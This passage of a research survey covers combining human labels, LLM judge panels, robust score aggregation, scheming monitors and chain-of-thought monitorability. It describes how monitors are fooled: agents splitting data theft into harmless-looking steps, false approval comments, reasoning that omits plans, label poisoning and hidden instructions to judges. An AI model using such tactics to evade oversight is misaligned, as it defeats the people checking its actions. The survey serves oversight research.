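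The evidence for a reduction comes from experiments. Yang and colleagues reversed 30 percent of 160,000 labels and measured how far the trained model was from one trained on clean labels, where zero means identical behaviour. When the attacker had reversed the most influential labels, the defence cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. It helped much less against an attacker steering toward a chosen target. A penalty for moving away from the starting model gave a distance of 0.130, and adding the defence lowered this to 0.118. With fewer reversed labels, the lost data could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee also fails if K is too low, and it covers only models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, which excludes current language models.

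Other guarantees assume that an attacker can alter a share ε of the comparisons at will. Mandal (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describes the first methods with such guarantees for learning from a fixed set of preferences. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), earlier work bounds the resulting loss in proportion to √ε, so reducing altered comparisons from 4 to 1 percent only halves the bound. The 2026 paper proves a bound nearly proportional to ε for systems with several agents, if the data cover all the relevant behaviour well. These results describe how the worst-case loss grows with ε, so a developer can't use them to predict how many mistakes a model will make.

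Labelers paid a fixed sum per item earn more per hour if they copy a colleague or paste in an AI model's answer, though they may have no wish to influence the model. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 11 percent of workers on Prolific, a platform for research participants, admitted having used AI on a task. In a separate sample of work histories, researchers approved 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions banned AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) gave the same survey to about 50 people each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and flagged 8 percent on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk for AI use. On Mechanical Turk, 41 percent also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination.

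Dawid and Skene's method would count copied labels as independent confirmation, as it did with Dan and Eve. Pasted reasons cause a similar problem, because ten justifications from one language model may contain the same mistake in different words. MicroTalk and Cicero recruited on Mechanical Turk before such models were widely available. A filter for complex writing would now probably favor pasted text. Cicero disabled copying and pasting, but a worker can still retype an answer.

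### Disagreement about values

Two labelers may agree about everything a joke implies and still disagree about whether it is offensive. If neither is mistaken, there is no true label for any method to recover. If 60 percent of labelers accept such jokes, Dawid and Skene's method will treat the other 40 percent as error-prone and may give them less weight on factual questions too. Discussion may not settle such disagreements either. Schaekermann (2018) notes that earlier studies of deliberation mostly assumed that people could resolve every disagreement.

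Reasons can still help separate facts from values. If one labeler rejects a medical answer because the dose is wrong and another because the tone is blunt, the developer can check the dose and treat the objection to the tone as a preference.

For the preferences that remain, a developer can look for a model that serves the labelers well. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) aims for the highest average benefit and assumes that the labelers represent the population. Another approach maximizes the benefit to the worst-off labeler, and choosing between these aims is a value judgment. Suppose one model gives nine labelers 10 points each and the tenth none, and another gives all ten 8 points each. The first has the higher average, 9 to 8, but the second is better for the worst-off labeler.

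Labelers with different values also have a motive to misreport them. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can make one existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that no labeler cares about. But with k labelers, any method under which nobody can gain by lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. Such a method must either follow one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed options, and either approach can suit almost everyone badly.

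They propose estimating how much each labeler values each feature of a response, then taking the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. This resembles a premise-based vote in which the premises are values. Labelers gain little by lying under this method. The result approaches the best average as the number of labelers grows, provided each labeler also supplies many more labels. The proof assumes that a model can achieve any combination of features. That assumption fails if, for example, a more complete answer has to be longer.

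A developer can also leave disputed items unlabeled. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) asked 400 people about committees that had split over conflicting arguments. One committee had to decide whether to stockpile flu medicine on the advice of an expert whom journalists accused of a financial interest. Participants chose whether the committee should follow its larger side or declare itself undecided, and 64 percent of responses favored the larger side. Support was lower when the decision would harm a particular person (59 percent, compared with 68 percent otherwise) and when the committee had split six to four instead of nine to one. People with these views would probably be more willing to leave an item unlabeled if the label could get a user banned and the labelers were narrowly divided.

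## Panels of AI judges that vote

Developers often have a language model grade other models' answers because human graders are slow and expensive. In early 2024 the usual judge was OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing it with a panel of three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). They wanted to reduce cost and to address judges' tendency to prefer their own outputs. In one ranking, GPT-4 placed another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters placed it fourth.

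Each panel member judged an answer alone. The panel took a majority vote on whether the answer was right, or averaged the scores if the task used a scale. The researchers measured agreement with human graders by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On three sets of factual questions, the panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel cost about an eighth as much to run. Part of GPT-4's disadvantage came from its instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its score on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73. Haiku alone scored 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87, nearly as well as the panel.

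### Nine judges and two effective votes

The case for a mixed panel assumes that models from different companies make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tests this with nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The study used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

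To find the effective number of votes, we record a 1 whenever a judge is wrong about an item and a 0 whenever it is right. Suppose every judge's record has variance v, and any two records have correlation r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The sum of k records then has variance kv + k(k − 1)rv, where the second term comes from the pairs of judges. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average, v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent judges has variance v/n. The two are equal when

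n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. As the number of judges grows, this value approaches 1 / 0.391, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. Five judges are already worth 1.96 votes on average.

The study also simulated a panel in which each judge made the same kinds of mistakes as a real one, at the same rates on easy, medium and hard items, but voted independently of the others.

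| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Actual accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The panel fell 22, 14 and 7.6 points short of independent voting. It matched the best single judge on MNLI and did worse on the other two datasets. But an overseer needs questions with known answers to find the best judge, and the best judge may change from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI but scored only 68.3 percent on MNLI, below the panel.

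On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these cases, the judges mostly reported a contradiction where there was none. Unanimity was also weak evidence that a label was correct, since unanimous labels were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges.

Some of these items are debatable. For 22 of the 51, fewer than half the people chose the label that counted as correct. But the judges' errors overlapped on clear items too. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

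For comparison, the study estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. It simulated the ten people by drawing ten of each item's hundred labels at random, so they had no personal habits that carried over between items. A real panel whose members shared such habits might be worth fewer votes.

Choosing judges from different companies did not prevent them from making similar errors. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

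### Weighted votes and private reasoning

Giving better judges more weight recovered little of the lost accuracy. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires known answers, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0 to 72.2 percent and changed nothing on the other datasets. Dawid and Skene's method, which needs no known answers, lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7 percent but raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 89.5 percent. That gain closed 11 percent of the gap to independent voting, the most that either method closed on any dataset. A third method, which accounts for overlapping errors, closed 21 percent of the gap on a separate test of preferences but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2 percent.

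Weights only change how much influence each vote has. If all nine judges choose the same wrong label, any positive weights will still produce that label. The judges' accuracies on MNLI also ranged only from 64 to 72 percent, so weighting by accuracy was almost the same as counting votes equally.

The panel did slightly worse when its judges reasoned before voting. Each judge wrote out its reasoning privately, and the panel counted only the final labels. The average correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.94, and accuracy fell from 72.0 to 69.2 percent. The study attributes this to the models reasoning alike and so making the same errors, though it did not compare what they wrote. This was still verdict aggregation, because one judge's sound argument could not be used to correct another's mistake.

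### Larger panels and newer models

Adding many more judges has not helped much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave the same three tasks to 32 models and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also estimated that it would take between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen human labels to match the full spread of human opinion as closely as the panel did. When they measured how varied the judges' deviations from human opinion were, they got between 4.2 and 6.5. An effective number of votes therefore means little without the measure used to calculate it.

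Choosing members for their variety helped a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with judges that ranked 15th or lower. On every dataset, they found a swap that made the panel more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The search relied on known answers, so an overseer would need trusted labels to repeat it.

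Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares several panels whose judges pick the better response in each of 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
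| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate, because its members were individually much better. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the large mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent for the three leading models.

A panel with few effective votes can still beat its best member, although the nine-judge panel did not. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations that checks labels for products sold online. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes but outperformed every individual judge.

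The effective number of votes can rise when a panel gets worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* describes an experiment that reversed the reference labels on a fifth of 2,000 pairs. In the pairs chosen, judges with a known bias toward one position had already supported the response that now counted as wrong. The majority was wrong on at least 98.8 percent of the reversed pairs, but the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0 because the errors were now concentrated in one group of judges and the average correlation across the whole panel fell.

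Correlated votes can also mislead someone comparing two AI systems. In samples of 100 items, a statistical test that treated ten judges' votes as 1,000 separate observations found a significant difference 79 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a test that treated each item as one observation.

### Judges that favor similar models

Overlapping errors are also common outside these panels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026)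 reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

These errors also bias grading. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, since a judge marks a right answer wrong if its own answer would be different.

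*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the mistakes of nine judges were to those of 39 models they graded. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent.

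Excluding a model from the panel that grades its answers therefore doesn't remove this bias. If the panel's members resemble both one another and the model they grade, a majority may accept the same wrong answers. Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their results are correlations, and they did not test whether making a judge less similar to the model it grades would change the judge's scores.

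### Averages that withstand corrupted scores

A panel protects better when only a minority of its members fail. Suppose three judges score a response that deserves 3 out of 10.

| What happens | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three judge it well | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| One obeys a hidden instruction to give a 10 | 2, 3, 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Two obey the instruction | 2, 10, 10 | 7.3 | 10 |
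| All three overrate it by 5 points | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 8 |

If one of three judges is corrupted, the median always stays within the range of the two honest scores. If two are corrupted, they can set the median to any score they like, and it may be further from the truth than the mean. If two honest judges mistakenly give a 10, the median is 10, which may also be further from the truth than the mean. When all three judges overrate the response, taking the median removes none of the error.

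In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) tested the geometric median as a way to combine scores from judges that rate several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and correctness. It treats each judge's scores as a point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. Taking a separate median for each quality can miss a set of scores that is unusual only in combination. For three judges scoring a single quality, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median.

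In one study, researchers formed panels of three judges from a pool of 13 open-weight models and replaced individual judges' scores with corrupted ones, at rates from 0 to 50 percent. The results depended on the kind of corruption.

- When corrupted scores were all zero, or the reverse of the correct scores, the geometric median and the mean usually performed about equally well.
- When each corrupted score was randomly either the lowest or the highest possible, the geometric median did better than both the mean and the separate medians. At a corruption rate of 30 percent, one panel's typical error on a test with a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean.
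- When corrupted scores could be far outside the scale, the mean failed completely. At a rate of 40 percent, its typical error on the same test was about 4,951 points for another panel, compared with 9.2 for the geometric median. The separate medians also did well here.

The last comparison overstates the mean's weakness, because an overseer can reject a score of several thousand on a scale that ends at 4. The random extremes are a fairer test, since every score is possible on that scale. With no corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4 percent larger than the mean's. The mean was also slightly better when the researchers added unbiased random noise.

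The higher corruption rates were more than three judges can withstand. If each judge's scores are corrupted independently 30 percent of the time, two or more judges are corrupted on about 22 percent of responses, and at 50 percent, on half of them. Acharya and colleagues prove a limit on the geometric median's error when fewer than half the judges are corrupted, but the proof assumes that the uncorrupted judges are right on average, so it doesn't cover a bias they share.

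This kind of corruption can also happen by accident. Some judges formatted their answers badly, and the software recorded those answers as zeros. This affected 0.6 percent of scores on one test and 33 percent of the smallest judge's scores on another. When all the judges work properly and agree, the rule for combining scores hardly matters. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models graded diagnoses, and the median had no clear advantage over the mean because the judges' scores were so close.

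### Errors that a vote cannot correct

A vote can correct mistakes that are scattered among the judges, but not mistakes that most of them share. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven judges from different companies read 3,241 computer programs and voted on whether each was correct. Shu checked the verdicts by running a full set of tests. The majority was wrong about 569 programs. In 199 of these cases the vote was four to three, so one more correct vote could have changed the result. In the other 370, at least five of the seven judges were wrong.

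Shu then replaced one vote from the majority side with the result of running about a fifth of the tests. This can change the outcome only when the vote is four to three, as it was for 16 percent of the programs. Overall accuracy still rose from 82.4 to 85.6 percent. In a related experiment, replacing a randomly chosen judge also improved accuracy, although the effective number of votes hardly changed. That number is an average over all the programs, so a large improvement on a few of them can have little effect on it.

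Running a check only when the vote is close leaves the judges' shared errors in place. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead checks a panel's acceptances of factual claims against evidence when the judges are likely to have missed the same error. In Shu's experiment, the partial tests alone gave 87.6 percent accuracy, better than any combination with the panel's votes that Shu reports for these programs. The partial tests had an advantage because they came from the full set that defined a correct program, so they could never reject a correct program. But they could also overrule a unanimous panel, which a single extra vote cannot do.

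## Monitors that raise alarms

A grading panel judges similar numbers of right and wrong answers, but a monitor looks for rare events, such as an AI agent deleting files its user needs, among thousands of harmless sessions. The monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate therefore matter separately.

In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), a monitor is a language model with a prompt. It reads the user's requests, the agent's actions and their results, writes out its reasoning, and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. A score at or above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. The researchers found that this scale worked much better than a yes-or-no answer when false alarms had to be rare. They removed the agent's chain of thought from the record given to the monitor, but other monitors do read it. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*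 (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers typically have one advanced agent review both the actions and the written reasoning of another.

### Rules for combining alarms

An overseer with several monitors can act when any monitor raises an alarm, when a majority do, only when all do, or when their mean score reaches a threshold. Suppose three monitors each catch 60 percent of bad cases and raise false alarms on 2 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Under the any-alarm rule, a bad case escapes only if all three monitors miss it, which has probability 0.4³ = 0.064. A harmless case raises no alarm with probability 0.98³ = 0.941. The last two columns apply the rates to 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad.

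| Rule | Bad cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 60% | 2% | 60 | 1,998 |
| Any alarm | 93.6% | 5.9% | 94 | 5,875 |
| Majority | 64.8% | 0.12% | 65 | 118 |
| Unanimous | 21.6% | 0.0008% | 22 | 1 |

The majority rule does better than a single monitor on both rates, and about a third of its alarms are correct. Switching to the any-alarm rule catches 29 more bad cases but requires about 200 extra reviews for each additional case caught.

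The mean also depends on how high each monitor's suspicion score is. With a threshold of 7, scores of 9, 2 and 2 raise an alarm under the any-alarm rule but not under the mean, which is 4.3. Scores of 6, 6 and 6 raise no alarm under any of the rules, unless the overseer sets a lower threshold for the mean.

Overseers can adjust every threshold, so it is fairer to compare the rules at the same rate of false alarms. Suppose each monitor's scores follow one bell curve for harmless cases and another, equally wide, for bad cases. If we set the thresholds so that each rule flags 2 percent of harmless cases, the three monitors catch 82 percent of bad cases under the any-alarm rule, 87 percent under the unanimous rule, 92 percent under the majority rule and 97 percent under the mean. But the any-alarm rule can do better when monitors look for different things. If only one monitor can recognize data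 theft and scores a case 10 while the other two score it 1, the mean is only 4.

All these gains require errors that are at least partly independent. If the three monitors always give the same score, either all of them raise an alarm or none does, so every rule catches 60 percent of bad cases and flags 2 percent of harmless ones. If they behave as one monitor in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the majority rule catches 62.4 percent of bad cases and flags 1.06 percent of harmless ones, about nine times as many false alarms as with full independence.

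Multiplying the monitors' miss rates also magnifies any error in measuring them. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) describes a monitor that missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated the test cases. Three independent monitors would all miss about one attack in 125 million at the lower rate and about one in 82 at the higher rate.

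Companies can also arrange monitors in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before people respond: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that acts as reviewer, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. If each layer in such a system receives only what the previous one flagged, a case reaches people only when every layer flags it, as under the unanimous rule. Four layers that each independently flag 90 percent of the bad cases they receive would send about 66 percent of all bad cases to people. But an investigator can gather new evidence, so a later layer may do more than judge the same material again.

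### Agreement among real monitors

In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested whether varied panels detect more. The study used 24 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from nine lineages (families of models with the same pretraining). Each model scored 1,375 short programs, 172 of which contained a deliberate hidden flaw, and Jha averaged the scores of panel members. Jha measured detection only at false alarm rates up to 10 percent, on a scale where a perfect monitor gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.05.

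The best single monitor reached 0.803 and the best pair 0.808. Jha attributes the difference to picking the best of many pairs on the same test. In a stricter comparison, Jha chose monitors using one set of programs and tested them on another, with flaws from six different models. The best single monitor scored 0.733, the best panel of three 0.723, and the best panel of four 0.676.

Choosing monitors because they disagree worked poorly. Better monitors agreed with the others more because they found the same real flaws, while weak monitors disagreed because each made its own mistakes. A panel of three that Jha selected only for disagreement scored 0.068, barely better than guessing. Pairing a monitor with an equally skilled partner from another lineage didn't measurably improve detection either, although the study could not rule out a small benefit.

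These results seem to conflict with earlier work by Koran and colleagues, who found that 94.6 percent of their varied five-monitor panels beat a single stronger model at about the same cost. But Jha uses a harder test, comparing each panel with its own best member. Among six versions of one model with different prompts, the best panel scored 0.226, compared with 0.149 for the standard prompt and 0.228 for the best single prompt. An overseer with enough labeled examples to identify the best prompt may therefore need no panel. Jha also tested only averaging, which provides little evidence about the any-alarm rule, and the largest monitor in the study was much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

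### Monitors from the same family as the agent

Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. Such a monitor may share the agent's blind spots, much as AI judges share errors with the models they grade.

A monitor may also be lenient toward its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated identical actions as safer and more correct when they attributed those actions to themselves. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The bias was strongest when the model had just generated the action.

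Reviewing the action in a fresh session, without naming its author, should reduce this leniency but wouldn't remove a shared blind spot. Jha's finding on lineage doesn't settle how much a shared origin matters here, because none of the 24 monitors was a copy of a model that had written the flaws.

### Joining weak clues

An overseer can also pass along what each monitor noticed instead of the monitor's score. Suppose an agent works on a company's computers, three monitors each read a different kind of record, and the alarm threshold is 7.

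| Monitor | Observation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| File access | The agent copied the customer database to a folder called "temp" | 4 |
| Commands | The agent compressed the contents of "temp" into "photos.zip" | 3 |
| Network traffic | The agent uploaded "photos.zip" to a public website | 3 |

Programmers often copy a database for testing, compress a folder or upload pictures, so the low scores are reasonable. No monitor raises an alarm, and the mean score is 3.3. But a reader with all three observations might well give the session a 9, because matching the folder and file names reveals that the customer database is now on a public website under a misleading name.

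Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch this session, but it would also flag every session in which an agent uploads pictures. No rule that uses only the scores can separate this session from a harmless one with the same scores. In another session, for example, an agent might copy the database to "temp", compress a different folder that really contains photographs, and upload those. The monitors would again give 4, 3 and 3.

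Each observation needs enough detail for the reader to connect it to the others. If the third monitor reported only that the agent had uploaded an archive, the reader couldn't match the upload to the database. *Back to Basics* (2026) includes instructions for a model that selects evidence for a later decision. The model must choose at least ten steps from the record, if there are that many, and include both the source and the destination when together they establish a suspicious flow. It may also choose evidence of innocent behaviour. Combining observations can therefore also prevent a false alarm, for example when one monitor sees an agent delete a folder and another has seen the user ask for the deletion.

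A single monitor that read everything might make the same connections, but the steps may be far apart or in different users' sessions. The system in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) stores each new request with earlier requests on related subjects. In rare cases it sends suspicious records to another monitor, which judges whether they belong to one coordinated attack. The researchers tested it on 50 attacks that were spread over several sessions and mixed with harmless traffic. With false alarms on 1.47 percent of harmless conversations, it caught 65.8 percent of attacks, compared with 55 percent for the best monitor that scored each session separately. At another setting it caught 85 percent with a false alarm rate of 4.3 percent, while the monitor that scored sessions separately had a false alarm rate of 9 percent when it caught as many.

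This is evidence that joining records helps when an attacker has divided the work into harmless-looking pieces. The alternative was one monitor applied to each session, not a panel that pooled its scores, so this doesn't directly compare the two ways to combine monitors. A direct test would run two versions with the same monitors, cases and amount of computing, one combining the monitors' scores and the other combining their observations. No published study appears to have done this, so it is unknown how often joined observations would beat pooled scores on ordinary traffic.

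### Observations in the agent's own words

Much of what a monitor might pass on comes from the agent. The agent in the example chose the name "photos.zip" and could have added a comment that the security team had approved the upload. If the monitor of its commands quotes this comment, the reader may believe it and dismiss the other two observations. If the monitors passed on only scores, a monitor that believed the comment would lower only its own score, and an alarm from either of the others would still count under the any-alarm rule. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an agent's reasoning is the main clue.

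An overseer can reduce the risk by having monitors pass on facts from the computer's records, such as destinations and times, and mark the agent's explanations as unconfirmed. The overseer can also let any sufficiently high score raise an alarm, whatever the reader concludes. This keeps the protection of the any-alarm rule, but the reader can no longer clear a false alarm when the user did ask for the deletion.

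### How much chains of thought reveal

A model's chain of thought may state an intention that no single action reveals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls reading the chain of thought a promising but imperfect method of oversight, and warns that it might be fragile.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) measures the benefit of reading the chain of thought by comparing two ideal monitors, one that reads only the prompt and one that also reads the chain of thought. If the first could predict cheating correctly in 70 percent of cases and the second in 90 percent, the chain of thought would add 20 percentage points of accuracy. Real monitors may gain less because they overlook clues. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) tests whether a human could use the reasoning,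 and treats the result as a lower limit on what monitors in general could learn from it. A chain of thought can pass this test and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

In at least some models, the reasoning is much more informative than the actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times before producing each word. Monitors that saw only the models' actions or final answers did much worse than those that saw the chain of thought. In several examples the researchers selected, more loops led a small model to omit from its answer how it had used a cue in the prompt, though its chain of thought still explained this.

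Recent measurements suggest that this advantage is shrinking. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this lack of control as reassuring, because a model that can't choose what its reasoning reveals will struggle to hide a plan. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) was less optimistic. It measures how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they control what one contains. Models that predict text better after pretraining tend to do better without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

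AISI found a similar trend when it tested models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any reasoning. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models do this without instructions. Monitors that read only actions can't fully replace monitors that read reasoning, because recent models also avoided their alarms more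 often in simulated tests.

If a chain of thought omits a plan, all the monitors that read it share the same error, and neither a vote nor a later reader can correct that error from the text alone. The omission would not affect the reader in the database example, because the connection lay entirely in the agent's actions.

Training may restore some of the lost information. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about the model's output. The method uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. The method improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after earlier training. In models without this problem, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

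## Merging reasoning written independently

When a model writes several chains of thought for one question, an overseer can count their final answers or combine their steps. The usual baseline, self-consistency, is a majority vote over one model's sampled answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, found that self-consistency raised a small model's accuracy from 74.2 to 80.8 percent on grade-school word problems, but only from 11.7 to 12.5 percent on much harder competition problems.

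### Reading the responses instead of counting them

The simplest way to use the reasoning is to give all the responses to another model, a summarizer, which writes its own answer. In principle, a summarizer can succeed where any vote would fail. Suppose the right answer is yes if an odd number of three facts are true, and no otherwise. Two models each report one fact, and the summarizer knows the third. Each report alone is no better than a coin toss as a guess at the answer, but the summarizer can work out the answer every time. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case of this kind. An ideal summarizer is always right when given two such reports, but only 80 percent accurate when given reports from two models that are each right 80 percent of the time.

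Their experiments show a smaller advantage. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions under five prompts, giving 40 responses to each question. The researchers tried several voting rules and several ways of choosing five responses for a summarizer to read.

| Questions | Best vote | Best summarizer reading five responses |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 64.4% | 65.4% |
| Cause and effect | 81.6% | 81.2% |
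| Expert knowledge | 76.2% | 76.5% |

Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence for using the text of the responses, but the differences are tiny. The choice of summarizer mattered more. On the competition problems, a model called Aya reached 71.4 percent when it read three well-chosen responses, clearly better than voting. AceReason reached at most 50.2 percent with five responses, far below voting. A model's skill at solving the problems was a poor guide to its skill at summarizing, since Aya solved only about a quarter of them alone and AceReason solved more than a third.

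### Weighting steps by how many chains state them

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines chains by a formula instead. Four small open-weight models each write three chains for a question without seeing the others' work. A larger model, the extractor, divides each chain into steps and records which earlier steps each one relies on. A program then groups steps with similar meanings, and a language model checks whether the steps in each group make the same claim. Each chain counts at most once towards a step.

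The weight of a step depends on how many chains state it and how well supported its premises are. For a fact taken from the question, the weight W is just α, the share of chains that state it. For any other step c, the formula is

W(c) = α(c) × max φ(h),

where h is a set of premises from which some chain derives the step, and φ(h) is the average weight of the premises in that set. The maximum picks out the best-supported derivation. In the researchers' example, 8 of 12 chains state a step, and they derive it from two sets of premises with strengths of 0.5 and 0.3. The step's weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The same formula gives a weight to each final answer, and the answer with the largest weight wins.

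A minority answer can win under this rule. Suppose all 12 chains start from the same facts, which have weight 1, and each draws one intermediate conclusion before answering. Seven chains answer yes, but no more than two of them share an intermediate conclusion. The other five answer no and all share one intermediate conclusion. The best-supported intermediate conclusion for yes has weight 2/12, so yes gets 7/12 × 2/12 = 0.10. No gets 5/12 × 5/12 = 0.17 and wins.

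Parulekar and colleagues tested the method on questions about law, science, medicine, logic and short stories. It was right 69.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for a majority vote over the same reasoning chains. Its advantage over voting came from questions where the vote was close. ReConcile and Mixture-of-Agents, in which the models read each other's answers, scored 69.5 percent and 70.3 percent.

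| Lead of the most common answer, as a share of chains | Share of questions | Majority vote | Weighted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 5.3% | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| Under 25% | 13.6% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| 25% to under 50% | 16.9% | 55.0% | 54.5% |
| 50% to under 100% | 40.2% | 74.3% | 74.2% |
| Unanimous | 24.0% | 87.4% | 87.4% |

When answers tie, voting can only pick one at random. The weights raised accuracy on ties by 8.6 points before rounding (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 16.9), and this improvement accounts for the entire average gain. In one tie on a tax question, six chains reached the right answer by applying the correct tax bracket, while the main argument for the wrong answer depended on a miscalculation that appeared in only two chains.

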